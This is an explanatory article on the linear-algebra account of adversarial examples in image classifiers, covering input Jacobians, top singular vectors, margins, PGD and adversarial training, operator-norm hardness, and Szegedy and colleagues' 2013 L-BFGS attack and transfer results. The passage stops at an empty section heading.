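# Adversarial perturbations, the top singular vector of the input Jacobian, and the linear explanation of adversarial examples

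## Adversarial examples, the input Jacobian and singular vectors

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. For example, an altered photograph may look the same as the original to a person, but an image classifier gives it a different label, often with high confidence. Most research concerns neural networks that classify images, though the effect also appears in speech recognition, text classification and malware detection.

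Adversarial examples are older than deep learning. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces them to a 1988 paper by Kearns and Li, and then to 2004, when two groups demonstrated them against spam filters. Those filters were linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues and Biggio and colleagues independently used gradients to construct such inputs for neural networks, and Szegedy's group coined the term "adversarial examples".

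One explanation of adversarial examples uses a linear approximation of the network. A small enough perturbation to an input changes the output by approximately the input Jacobian times the perturbation. Among small perturbations of a given length, those along the Jacobian's top right singular vector change the output most under this approximation.

### What the attacker may do

Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021), in *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, give the common formal definition. For an image x, the attacker looks for a perturbation δ, with size below a fixed limit, such that the classifier labels x + δ differently from x. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce the wrong label the attacker chose beforehand. This definition excludes some attacks, such as a conspicuous printed patch in one corner of the picture,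 and the linear account explains little about them.

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its architecture and weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Few real attackers know this much, but NIST studies this case because it tests a system against the worst adversary. The white-box setting is also the natural one for the linear account, because anyone who has the weights can compute the derivatives exactly.

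The running example is CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, stored as 1,024 red values, then 1,024 green, then 1,024 blue (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). An image is therefore a list of 3,072 numbers, or a point in 3,072-dimensional space, and a perturbation is a short vector from that point to a nearby one.

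Nobody has a good formula for what a human eye will notice, so researchers use norms as a stand-in and measure how long a perturbation is (Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt, 2020, *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification*). The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of all 3,072 squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest single change, however many other numbers change. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) uses benchmark limits for CIFAR-10 of 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1.

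Each of these two limits allows perturbations that the other forbids. Under the ℓ∞ limit, an attacker can move all 3,072 numbers by 8 steps on the 255-step scale. That perturbation has an ℓ2 length of √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, which is three and a half times the ℓ2 limit of 0.5. Under the ℓ2 limit, an attacker who changes every number equally can move each by only 2.3 steps, but one who changes a single number can shift it by half its range, which the ℓ∞ limit forbids. Bunzel treats the ℓ2 limit as the weaker threat.

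### Logits, margin and gradient

A CIFAR-10 classifier takes 3,072 numbers as input and outputs ten raw class scores, called logits. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities but preserves their order, so the predicted class is the one with the largest logit. The margin is the predicted class's logit minus a rival class's logit. If "cat" scores 5.0 and "dog" scores 3.5, the margin of cat over dog is 1.5. The label changes once a perturbation pushes the margin over some rival below zero.

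Training minimises a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. Here, the loss gradient is the derivative of that loss with respect to the input, with the weights held fixed. It has 3,072 entries, one for each pixel value, and each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel value rises.

The input Jacobian, J, holds more information. It is the matrix of derivatives of every logit with respect to every pixel value, taken at one particular image, so for CIFAR-10 it has ten rows and 3,072 columns. Row i is the gradient of logit i. For a small perturbation δ,

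f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Jδ,

where f(x) is the list of logits. The chain rule connects the Jacobian to the loss gradient:

∇ₓL = Jᵀ ∇_z L,

where ∇_z L is the derivative of the loss with respect to the ten logits. For the usual cross-entropy loss, that derivative is the list of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the entry for the correct class. The loss gradient is thus a weighted sum of the ten rows of J. An attacker who changes the loss function changes the weights in that sum and nothing else.

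### Why a ReLU network is linear in pieces

For many networks the approximation above is exact over a certain neighbourhood of the image. Each layer of a ReLU network multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds a fixed vector, and passes every resulting number through the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer omits the ReLU and delivers the logits. At any given input, then, each hidden unit is either on, and multiplies its number by 1, or off, and multiplies it by 0. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, write the on/off settings of each layer as a diagonal matrix Φ of ones and zeros. For a network with three layers of weights the Jacobian is

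J = W₃ Φ₂ W₂ Φ₁ W₁,

and every further layer adds another pair of factors. The fixed vectors drop out because they do not vary with the input. Convolutional layers, which most image classifiers use, fit the same formula, since a convolution is also a matrix multiplication.

Of J's factors, only the Φ matrices depend on the image. As long as no hidden unit switches on or off, these matrices and J stay the same, and the network's output is exactly J times the input plus a constant. The set of inputs that share one on/off pattern is a linear region, and these regions tile the input space.

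The input Jacobian of a ReLU network with two inputs, two hidden units and two logits can be computed by hand. Suppose the hidden units compute x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ before the ReLU, the first logit is three times the first hidden value, and the second logit equals the second hidden value. At the input (2, 1), the hidden values are 3 and 1, so both units are on. The logits are 9 and 1, and the Jacobian has rows (3, 3) and (1, −1). At the input (1, 2), the second unit receives −1 and switches off. The second row of the Jacobian becomes (0, 0), so small changes to the input no longer affect the second logit. The line x₁ = x₂ separates the inputs where the second unit is on from those where it is off.

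In a real classifier with many thousands of hidden units, a perturbation of 8/255 may well cross many such borders. The formula for J is then no longer exact at the perturbed input, though it may still be a good approximation if neighbouring regions have similar Jacobians. Local linearity describes how accurate the approximation is over a perturbation the size of an attack, which can only be determined by measuring trained networks.

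### The ball and the ellipsoid

The singular value decomposition splits any matrix into a rotation, a stretching along perpendicular axes, and another rotation. J maps the ball of perturbations with ℓ2 length at most 1 to an ellipsoid of logit changes. The half-lengths of the ellipsoid's axes are the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, and the directions of the axes in logit space are the left singular vectors u₁, u₂, …. The right singular vectors v₁, v₂, … are the input directions that J sends onto these axes, so Jv₁ = σ₁u₁.

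For the small network at (2, 1), the ball is a disc and the ellipsoid is an ellipse. A step of length 1 along v₁, which raises both inputs equally, changes the logits by (4.24, 0). A step of length 1 along v₂, which raises the first input and lowers the second, changes them by (0, 1.41). The singular values are therefore 4.24 and 1.41, and the ellipse is three times as long as it is wide.

The gain in a direction is the ratio of the size of the output change to the size of the input change. The top singular vector v₁ has the greatest gain of any direction, because J maps it to the tip of the ellipsoid's longest axis, and no point of the ellipsoid is farther from its centre. This gain, σ₁, is the spectral norm of J.

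With ten logits, J has at most ten non-zero singular values. It maps the ball in 3,072 dimensions onto an ellipsoid in at most ten, and at least 3,062 perpendicular input directions leave the logits unchanged, to first order. A random perturbation lies mostly along those directions, so its typical (root-mean-square) gain is at most σ₁ × √(10/3,072), less than a seventeenth of the gain along v₁. This helps to explain why classifiers that tolerate random noise fail against a chosen perturbation of the same length. But the bound holds for every matrix of this shape, trained or not, so the contrast with random noise is not evidence of anything specific to neural networks.

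The top right singular vector gives the direction of greatest output change when perturbations are limited in ℓ2 norm. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the allowed perturbations form a cube instead of a ball, so the best direction is generally different. The best direction also depends on which output change the attack is meant to produce. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) uses the same mathematics on a network that predicts brain activity at many locations at once. The top right singular vector maximises the total change in predicted activity, but the best attack on one location uses that location's own gradient. Similarly, a classifier's label depends on the difference between two logits, not on the total change in all ten.

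### Repeated attacks and adversarial training

Projected gradient descent (PGD) builds a perturbation by repeatedly taking small steps that increase the loss. Each step follows the loss gradient or, under an ℓ∞ limit, the signs of its entries. If the total perturbation exceeds the allowed size after a step, PGD moves the image back to the nearest point within the limit. PGD recomputes the gradient, and so the linear approximation, at every step, whereas the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step using only the approximation at the original image.

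Adversarial training trains the network on images perturbed by an attack on its current weights, paired with their correct labels. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues used PGD as the attack in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). Their goal is to choose the weights that minimise the average, across images, of the highest loss that any allowed perturbation can cause.

Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, and 45.8% after 20 steps of PGD at the 8/255 limit. With ordinary training, the same kind of network reached 95.2% on unaltered images. Results have improved a good deal since. Of the 98 defended networks from 2018 to 2024 that Bunzel compares at this limit, the most robust classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly and 75.28% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

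### Direction and cause

The literature on the linear account contains two claims that are easily confused. The first is that the linear approximation at an image predicts the direction in which a successful attack will move that image. Roth and colleagues put this strongly when they write that the dominant singular vector determines the optimal perturbation. The second is the linear explanation, proposed by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy in 2014, that networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly in a high-dimensional space.

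For very small steps the claim about direction is close to trivial, since every differentiable function, fragile or not, has a linear approximation. The claim is informative only at the perturbation sizes attackers use, where the early evidence was mixed. Mądry and colleagues observed that for small perturbation limits the loss is often linear enough for FGSM to find nearly the same adversarial examples as PGD. With larger perturbations the correlation with the original gradient weakened, and some successful perturbations pointed partly against it. They compared perturbations with the loss gradient and not with v₁, so this is only indirect evidence about singular vectors, but it suggests that the linear approximation at the starting image becomes less accurate as the perturbation grows.

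Even if the Jacobian perfectly predicted the direction of adversarial perturbations, that would not settle whether linearity causes adversarial examples. The Jacobian of a purely linear classifier predicts the effect of every perturbation exactly, but if the classifier has wide margins and small singular values, no small perturbation changes its label. A classifier is fragile when its gain is large relative to its margin, which may or may not be true of a linear function. Evidence about the cause has to come from testing whether linear classifiers are fragile in general and whether networks become more robust as they become less linear.

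Researchers have not agreed on why adversarial examples exist. Machado and colleagues wrote in 2020 that no explanation of adversarial images had won full acceptance. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) still lists several, including local linearity, large input Jacobians, large singular values in the weight matrices, and a reliance on features that predict the label well but change under tiny perturbations. Large Jacobians and large singular values describe how strongly a network responds, which can be the same whether the network is nearly linear or sharply curved.

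## Why the top singular vector changes the output most, and when it changes the label

The input Jacobian J alone determines which perturbation of a given length changes the logits most. The perturbation that changes the label also depends on the margin and on how the predicted class's logit moves relative to the other logits. These two perturbations can be the same or perpendicular.

### The direction of greatest gain

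The right singular vectors v₁, v₂, … are perpendicular to one another and have length 1. Any perturbation δ is therefore a sum of pieces along these vectors, where the piece along vᵢ has size vᵢ·δ, plus a remainder that J sends to zero. Since Jvᵢ = σᵢuᵢ, the linear approximation f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Jδ changes the logits by

Jδ = Σ σᵢ (vᵢ·δ) uᵢ.

The left singular vectors uᵢ are perpendicular too, so Pythagoras' theorem gives the squared length of this change:

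‖Jδ‖² = Σ σᵢ² (vᵢ·δ)².

If an attacker's perturbation δ has ℓ2 length ε, its squared components (vᵢ·δ)² add up to ε². In the linear model, the squared length of the logit change is the sum of these components, each multiplied by σᵢ². Since σ₁² is the largest multiplier, the sum is largest when δ lies entirely along v₁, and no perturbation of length ε changes the logits by more than σ₁ε. If σ₁ and σ₂ are equal, any unit-length combination of v₁ and v₂ works equally well as the direction of δ, so the top singular vector is not unique.

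The formula squares the pieces, so their signs don't affect the result. Steps along v₁ and −v₁ change the logits by the same amount in opposite directions, so an attacker who knows only v₁ can't tell which step does harm.

Suppose a classifier with two inputs and two logits has a Jacobian with rows (3, 1) and (−3, 1). A step of length t along (1, 0) changes the logits by (3t, −3t), which has length √18 t ≈ 4.24t. A step of length t along (0, 1) changes them by (t, t), which has length √2 t ≈ 1.41t. The two steps are perpendicular, and so are the logit changes they produce, so the right singular vectors are v₁ = (1, 0), with σ₁ = √18, and v₂ = (0, 1), with σ₂ = √2.

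### Finding v₁ by forward and backward products

In larger networks nobody reads off the singular vectors by inspection. The power method finds v₁ by repeated multiplication. It starts from a random input direction w, multiplies it by J to get a logit change, multiplies that change by Jᵀ to return to input space, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. One round turns w = Σ aᵢvᵢ into

JᵀJw = Σ σᵢ² aᵢ vᵢ,

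up to the rescaling. The piece along vᵢ thus shrinks relative to the piece along v₁ by a factor of (σᵢ/σ₁)² in every round.

For the Jacobian with rows (3, 1) and (−3, 1), that factor is 2/18, or 1/9. Multiplying the starting vector (1, 1)/√2 by J gives (4, −2)/√2, and multiplying that by Jᵀ gives (18, 2)/√2. This round reduces the ratio of the second coordinate to the first from 1 to 1/9, and the next reduces it to 1/81. The angle to v₁ falls from 45 degrees to 6.3 and then to 0.7. The gain converges faster than the direction, reaching 99.5% of σ₁ after one round.

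Convergence is slow when the two largest singular values are close. If σ₂ is 95% of σ₁, the ratio of the v₂ component to the v₁ component is still 36% of its starting value after ten rounds. The method also fails if the starting direction has no component along v₁, but a random start avoids this with probability 1.

Both products can be computed without forming the full matrix. For a logit vector u, Jᵀu is the gradient of the scalar u·f(x) with respect to the input, so one backward pass computes it. Jw can be approximated by running the network at x and at a point slightly displaced along w, then dividing the difference in output by the size of the displacement. Forward-mode automatic differentiation computes Jw without this approximation.

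For a ten-class classifier this shortcut hardly matters, since ten backward passes produce all ten rows of J and any linear-algebra library can then compute the singular vectors. It matters a great deal for networks with large outputs. *JIVE* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses an image generator whose Jacobian has 65,536 rows and as many columns, about 4.3 billion entries. One round of the power method on that generator took 1.30 seconds, compared with 0.31 seconds for a forward pass.

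### How little a random direction does

Let δ be a random direction of length 1 in n dimensions. Its squared pieces along any full set of perpendicular axes sum to 1, and by symmetry each has the same average, 1/n. Averaging the formula for ‖Jδ‖² gives a mean squared gain of

(σ₁² + σ₂² + …)/n.

The input Jacobian of a classifier with K logits has at most K non-zero singular values, none larger than σ₁, so the root-mean-square gain of a random direction is at most σ₁√(K/n). This bound accounts for the factor of about 17 between v₁ and random noise on CIFAR-10, where K = 10 and n = 3,072. The factor is √307.2 ≈ 17.5 if all ten singular values are equal, and rises to √3,072 ≈ 55.4 if σ₁ is the only non-zero one.

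An image generator's Jacobian is square, so K equals n and the bound implies only that a random direction changes the output no more than v₁ does. Any large gap between the two must then come from the singular values themselves, so the measurements of Zhang and colleagues are more informative than the same ratio would be for a classifier.

A text-to-image generator turns random noise into a picture, and for a given prompt, different noise often leads to pictures with much the same composition. To increase variety, Zhang and colleagues perturb the noise along the top right singular vectors of the Jacobian of the predicted final image. They observed that random perturbations mostly fail to change the picture. They explain this using the formula above, since a random direction lies mostly along singular vectors with small singular values.

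In the generator FLUX.1-schnell, a random direction has on average 1/65,536 of its squared length along v₁. After one round of the power method, 62% of the direction's squared length lay along v₁ and 91.5% within the top four singular directions. Its gain was 198 times the root-mean-square gain of a random direction, and the maximum possible ratio for a matrix with 65,536 columns is √65,536 = 256. In a larger generator, SD3.5-Large-Turbo, the ratio was 322 and the maximum is 512. Both generators therefore concentrate most of their response in a few directions.

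The effect held for perturbations large enough to be useful. The group added a perturbation of length 12 to noise with a typical length of 256, choosing it at random from an estimate of the top four singular directions. Over 1,632 prompts with 16 images each, a diversity score that estimates the effective number of distinct images rose from 3.23 to 4.40. The images matched their prompts slightly less well (31.58 against 32.19 on a standard score), and an automatic rating of image quality fell from 0.671 to 0.612. In a separate comparison on the one-step version of FLUX.1-schnell, perturbations in random directions gave almost none of the gain in diversity.

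When the goal is to produce varied pictures, the direction of greatest output change is the right one to look for, since any large change in the picture adds variety. But a classifier's output can change a great deal while the label stays the same.

### What it takes to close a margin

Let m be the margin of the predicted class c over a rival j, and let d be the logit vector with 1 in position c, −1 in position j and 0 elsewhere. Then m = d·f(x), so in the linear model a perturbation δ changes m by d·Jδ = (Jᵀd)·δ. The vector Jᵀd, which is row c of the Jacobian minus row j, is the gradient of m with respect to the input.

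The fastest way to lower the margin at fixed ℓ2 length is to step directly against this gradient, and the step that brings the margin to zero has length

m / ‖Jᵀd‖.

This length is at least m/(√2 σ₁), because d has length √2 and Jᵀ stretches no vector by more than σ₁. The bound is exact only when d points along u₁ or −u₁, meaning that the largest possible output change raises one of the two logits and lowers the other by the same amount.

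So a small spectral norm protects the label from small perturbations, as far as the linear approximation holds. If the score for cat is 1.5 higher than the score for dog, a perturbation of ℓ2 length 0.5 can close that margin in the linear model only if σ₁ is at least 2.12. A large spectral norm makes a successful attack possible but doesn't guarantee one, and two small examples show both cases.

For the Jacobian with rows (3, 1) and (−3, 1), suppose the logits are 0.3 and −0.3, so the margin is 0.6. The lower bound on the length of a perturbation that changes the label is then 0.6/(√2 × √18) = 0.1. A step of 0.1 along −v₁, which adds (−0.1, 0) to x, changes the logits by (−0.3, 0.3) and makes both zero, so any longer step in that direction changes the label. The opposite step, 0.1 along +v₁, changes the logits by the same amount but doubles the margin to 1.2.

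Now suppose the rows are (4, 1) and (4, −1), and the logits are 1.0 and 0.8. The top singular vector is again (1, 0), with σ₁ = √32 ≈ 5.66. A step of length t along it changes the logits by (4t, 4t), so the margin stays at 0.2 for any t, positive or negative. A step of 0.1 along (0, −1), the second singular direction, changes the logits by (−0.1, 0.1), making both 0.9. This step reduces the margin to zero, although it changes the logits only a quarter as much as a step of the same length along v₁. The lower bound here is 0.025, a quarter of the true distance of 0.1, because it uses σ₁, which measures stretching along a direction that doesn't affect the margin.

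### Subtracting the mean logit

The problem in the second example is that v₁ adds the same number to every logit. This shift changes neither the label nor the softmax probabilities, so an analysis of labels can discard it. Subtracting the mean logit from every logit before computing singular vectors removes the shift. For the Jacobian, this means subtracting the average row from every row. This doesn't change any margin, because it subtracts the same amount from both logits in each pair.

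Centring turns the rows (4, 1) and (4, −1) into (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the top singular vector becomes (0, 1), the direction that closes the margin. In the first example, the centred rows are (3, 0) and (−3, 0), and v₁ stays at (1, 0). With two classes, centring always gives the direction that closes the margin, because the centred matrix has at most one non-zero singular value, and its singular vector lies along the gradient of the only margin.

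With more classes, the top singular vector can be a poor attack even after centring removes the common shift. The squared length of a centred logit change is proportional to the sum of the squared changes in all pairwise differences between logits, so the top singular vector may rank first because it changes the difference between two logits that are far apart. Suppose cat, dog and truck have logits 1.0, 0.8 and −5.0. A unit step along the first input changes them by (−1, −1, 2), and a unit step along the second changes them by (0.5, −0.5, 0). Both changes already sum to zero and they are perpendicular, so v₁ is the first input direction, with σ₁ = 2.45 and σ₂ = 0.71. Moving along v₁ raises truck's logit relative to the other two, and it equals cat's after a step of 2. The best attack moves along −v₂ and makes dog's logit equal cat's after a step of 0.2, a tenth as long. Moving along −v₁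 never changes the label, because it raises cat and dog equally and lowers truck.

### Where the loss gradient points

In practice most attackers follow the loss gradient, Jᵀr, where r is the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits. In terms of the singular vectors it is

Jᵀr = Σ σᵢ (uᵢ·r) vᵢ.

The weight on each input direction vᵢ is the product σᵢ(uᵢ·r). The singular value σᵢ measures how much the output changes when the input moves in that direction, and uᵢ·r measures how much that change raises the loss. The gradient points nearly along v₁, up to sign, only if σ₁|u₁·r| is much larger than the root sum of squares of the other products.

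Cross-entropy loss does the centring automatically. Its r is the vector of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the correct class's entry, so the entries sum to zero and a common shift of the logits doesn't change r·Jδ. In the example with rows (4, 1) and (4, −1), the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45. If the first class is correct, r is (−0.45, 0.45) and the loss gradient is (0, −0.90), which is perpendicular to v₁ and points along the step that closes the margin. In the other two-class example, with rows (3, 1) and (−3, 1), the loss gradient is (−2.13, 0). This lies along −v₁, so it also determines the sign of the step, which the singular vector alone does not.

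When there are many classes and the predicted class c is correct, r is the sum, over all rivals j, of the probability of class j times a vector with 1 in position j and −1 in position c. The loss gradient is therefore minus the sum of the margin gradients, each weighted by its rival's probability. Likely rivals dominate the sum. In the cat, dog and truck example above, truck has a probability of about 0.1%, and the loss gradient lies within one degree of −v₂, the best attack. When two or three rivals are about equally likely, the gradient combines their margin gradients and may not point along the shortest route to any of them.

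The gradient lines up closely with v₁ only if σ₁ is much larger than the other singular values or r happens to lie along u₁. In a ten-class classifier, the centred Jacobian has at most nine non-zero singular values. Suppose r has equal projections onto all nine left singular vectors and σ₁ is twice each of the other singular values. Then the component along v₁ accounts for a third of the gradient's squared length, and the angle between the gradient and v₁ is about 55 degrees. If σ₁ is ten times each of the others, the angle is still about 16 degrees.

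Sun's *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (2026 version) derives the same condition for regression and then measures the angles. A neural operator is a network that imitates a numerical solver for a differential equation, for instance by predicting a fluid's later velocity from its initial velocity. Sun's attacks aim to increase the gap e between the network's output and the solver's output on the same perturbed input. Here J is the Jacobian of e, and e replaces r, so the gradient of half the squared error is Jᵀe. There is no label, and shifting all outputs by the same amount counts as an error.

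Sun compared directions in 150 cases on the Burgers equation, a simple model of one-dimensional flow, using 25 inputs to each of six trained networks. The average angle between v₁ and the gradient was about 72 degrees. Two random directions in this 1,024-dimensional input space would typically be 88 or 89 degrees apart, so the gradient is much closer to v₁ than would be expected by chance. Perturbations from a repeated gradient attack were about 39 degrees from the gradient and 75 degrees from v₁, so v₁ would be a poor predictor of the attack's direction.

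The geometry behind this is simple. For a small perturbation in the linear model, the increase in half the squared error is

e·Jδ + ½‖Jδ‖².

The top singular vector maximises the second term. When the perturbation is small, the first term dominates, and it depends on whether the output moves towards or away from the solver's correct answer. A perturbation can move the output a long way and still leave it closer to the correct answer than it was before.

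The spectral norm still predicts fairly well which inputs are vulnerable, at least on the Burgers equation. For Sun's smallest perturbations, the damage from the attack had a correlation of 0.96 with σ₁ and 0.997 with the length of the gradient, both on logarithmic scales. For the largest perturbations, the correlations fell to 0.59 and 0.60. On the Navier–Stokes equations, σ₁ was the better predictor at the largest size (0.70 against 0.63), but this comparison used only 20 inputs. The ½‖Jδ‖² term matters more as perturbations grow, which may partly explain these results. Curvature, which neither measure captures, may also contribute.

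A training experiment gives clearer evidence that a network's greatest gain, the spectral norm σ₁, does not alone determine the damage from an attack. Sun trained a network adversarially on Darcy flow, the seepage of fluid through porous material. The average damage fell from 9.7 to 1.7 millionths and the length of the gradient fell by a third, but σ₁ almost doubled, from 0.00127 to 0.00235. The evidence is limited because Sun measured σ₁ at 25 inputs and the damage at 2,500, and did not repeat the training from other random starting points. Sun also attacked by flipping entries of a two-valued input, for which the small-step formula is only a rough guide.

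Roth and colleagues describe the loss gradient as a single iteration of the power method. Computing the gradient is the backward half of a round, starting from r instead of from a logit change Jw. They argue that one such step usually approximates v₁ poorly. A later section covers their proof that, under certain conditions, repeated gradient attacks carry out the full power method. Whether a better approximation to v₁ helps depends on the attacker's goal. In the example with rows (4, 1) and (4, −1), replacing the gradient with the exact v₁ would make a successful attack fail.

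### Other ways of measuring size

Everything so far measures both input and output changes in the ℓ2 norm. Many attacks instead limit the largest change to any single pixel value, and the (p,q)-operator norm covers such cases. It is the greatest gain when input changes are measured in the ℓp norm and output changes in the ℓq norm:

‖J‖ₚ,q = max ‖Jv‖_q over all v with ‖v‖ₚ = 1.

With p = q = 2 this is the spectral norm, and v₁ attains it. For other choices, finding the best v may be much harder. The table gives the rule for each of the nine common combinations, as Roth and colleagues list them. The values in brackets are for the Jacobian with rows (3, 1) and (−3, 1).

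| Input norm | Output in ℓ1 | Output in ℓ2 | Output in ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | largest ℓ1 norm of a column (6) | largest ℓ2 norm of a column (4.24) | largest absolute entry (3) |
| ℓ2 | NP-hard (6) | largest singular value (4.24) | largest ℓ2 norm of a row (3.16) |
| ℓ∞ | NP-hard (6) | NP-hard (4.47) | largest ℓ1 norm of a row (4) |

Under an ℓ1 limit, the best perturbation is easy to find because it puts the whole budget into one input, so we only need to compare the Jacobian's columns. It is also easy to find when only the largest change in any one logit counts, because we can solve for each logit separately and then compare rows.

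NP-hard means that no known method solves every instance in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the matrix, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. According to *Approximating q → p Norms of Non-Negative Matrices in Nearly-Linear Time* (2025), exact computation is NP-hard for general matrices whenever the input exponent is larger than the output exponent, as it is in all three hard entries in the table. When the exponents are equal, *Matrix P-norms are NP-hard to approximate if p ≠ 1, 2, ∞* (2009) proves hardness for every rational exponent other than 1 and 2. When the input exponent is smaller and 2 does not lie between the two, *Inapproximability of Matrix p → q Norms* (Bhattiprolu, Ghosh, Guruswami and colleagues, 2018) shows that no efficient algorithm can guarantee even a rough approximation, under a standard assumption about computational complexity.

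A version of the power method also exists for these norms. Under an ℓ∞ limit, it takes the sign of every entry instead of rescaling. *Estimating the matrix p → q norm* (2023) notes that this approach, which Boyd proposed in 1974, has no rigorous guarantee for arbitrary matrices. It can fail even on a two-by-two matrix. Let J have rows (2, 1) and (0, 2), with an ℓ∞ limit of 1 on the input and the ℓ2 norm on the output. Starting from (1, −1), multiplying by J gives (1, −2), multiplying by Jᵀ gives (2, −3), and the signs are (1, −1) again. The method therefore stops at a gain of √5 ≈ 2.24, although (1, 1) achieves √13 ≈ 3.61. Trying several random starts makes such failures less likely but doesn't rule them out.

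Hardness results describe the worst case as both dimensions of the matrix grow, so some of them need not apply to a classifier with ten logits. The greatest ℓ1 change in the logits under an ℓ∞ limit on the input equals the largest ℓ1 norm of Jᵀs over all lists s of ten plus or minus signs. There are 1,024 such lists, but s and −s give the same value, so 512 backward products are enough to compute the maximum exactly. The same enumeration works for an ℓ2 limit on the input. It does not work when the output change is measured in the ℓ2 norm, because the possible output directions then form a continuous sphere instead of a finite list.

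Finding a perturbation that closes a margin is far easier than finding one that maximises the total output change, because the margin is a single number and its change in the linear model is (Jᵀd)·δ. Roth and colleagues give the best perturbation for any linear function in closed form. Under an ℓ2 limit it points against the margin gradient Jᵀd, under an ℓ∞ limit it takes the opposite sign of every gradient entry, and under an ℓ1 limit it changes only the input whose gradient entry is largest in absolute value. The smallest step that closes the margin is m divided by the ℓ2, ℓ1 or ℓ∞ norm of Jᵀd respectively. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the greatest ℓ2 change in the logits is NP-hard to compute in general, but finding the smallest label-changing step for a ten-class classifier in the linear model takes only nine such divisions, one for each rival class.

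## Szegedy and colleagues, 2013: the first attack and the layer-by-layer bounds

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues used numerical optimisation to find adversarial examples. They also bounded how much each layer of a network can amplify a perturbation. Later writers trace the spectral view of adversarial examples to this paper, although the explanation it suggested for them was close to the opposite of the linear one.

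### The L-BFGS attack

The attacker starts with an image x, whose m pixel values run from 0 to 1, and chooses a wrong label l. The ideal perturbation r solves this problem:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to label(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ.

The second condition, the box constraint, keeps every pixel value in the valid range. The first is hard to optimise directly, because a label jumps from one class to another and has no useful derivative. Szegedy's group therefore replaced it with a loss that is small when the network gives l a high probability:

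minimise c|r| + loss(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ.

The loss term moves the image towards the wrong label, the length term keeps it near the original, and the constant c sets the balance. The group searched over values of c, running L-BFGS for each one, a standard optimiser that estimates curvature from the gradients at its recent steps. They describe looking for the smallest c that produces label l, but a larger c penalises length more heavily, so the shortest perturbation should come from the largest c that still succeeds. With a convex loss the method would solve the original problem exactly, but neural networks are not convex, so the perturbation it finds may be longer than necessary.

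L-BFGS recomputes the gradient as the image changes, so its success doesn't show that the linear approximation at the original image predicts the direction of the attack. The paper does not compare its perturbations with the gradient at the original image or with any singular vector.

The group attacked three kinds of network:

- small classifiers for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in 28 by 28 grey pixels
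- AlexNet, a convolutional network for the photographs of ImageNet
- QuocNet, a network with about a billion weights, trained without labels on some 10 million YouTube images, to which the group added a car detector

Szegedy and colleagues report that they found an adversarial example very close to the original for every network and every image they tested. They measured distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel value. On AlexNet, it averaged 0.0065 over 64 images, or 1.7 steps on the 255-step scale. For a 227 by 227 colour image, that is an ℓ2 length of about 2.6.

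On MNIST, average distortions of 0.058 and 0.065 were enough to make two networks with two hidden layers each misclassify every training image. Random noise five times as large caused errors on at most 5% of images. The figure for a linear classifier was 0.062, so it was about as fragile as the deeper networks. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, raised the linear classifier's figure to 0.14 but also raised its test error from 7.4% to 20%.

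### Transfer between networks

An adversarial example transfers if it also fools a network other than the one the attacker used to make it. In the first transfer experiment, Szegedy's group took training images altered for one MNIST classifier and gave them to the other classifiers. Images altered for the larger of the two hidden-layer networks fooled the smaller one 20.3% of the time, while images altered for the smaller one fooled the larger 6.6% of the time. Noise of size 0.1, larger than either perturbation, fooled neither network.

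Some of the higher error rates are weaker evidence of transfer than they seem. Images altered for the most heavily penalised linear classifier fooled the two networks with hidden layers 47% and 48% of the time, but those perturbations were more than twice as large as the ones made for the networks. The same linear classifier misclassified 21.2% of unaltered training images, so its 22.7% error rate on images altered for another model is hardly evidence of transfer.

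The group ran a second experiment to test whether transfer depends on shared training data. They split MNIST's 60,000 training images into halves and trained networks A and B on the first half and network C on the second. A and C each had two hidden layers of 100 units, while B had hidden layers of 123 and 456 units. The group altered test images for each network in turn and tested whether the changes transferred to the others. They then repeated the test after lengthening each perturbation to a distortion of 0.1 without changing its direction.

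| Images altered for | Distortion | Error of A | Error of B | Error of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| B | 0.059 | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| C | 0.058 | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| None (random noise) | 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| A, lengthened | 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| B, lengthened | 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| C, lengthened | 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
| None (random noise) | 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

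At the original length, perturbations transferred weakly to a network trained on the other half, at 5% to 8% compared with about 2% for noise. Longer perturbations transferred far better. So much of what the attack finds is a direction that can fool several networks, but a perturbation just long enough to fool one network is often too short to fool another. All these results come from small, fully connected networks on handwritten digits.

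### The product of the layer norms

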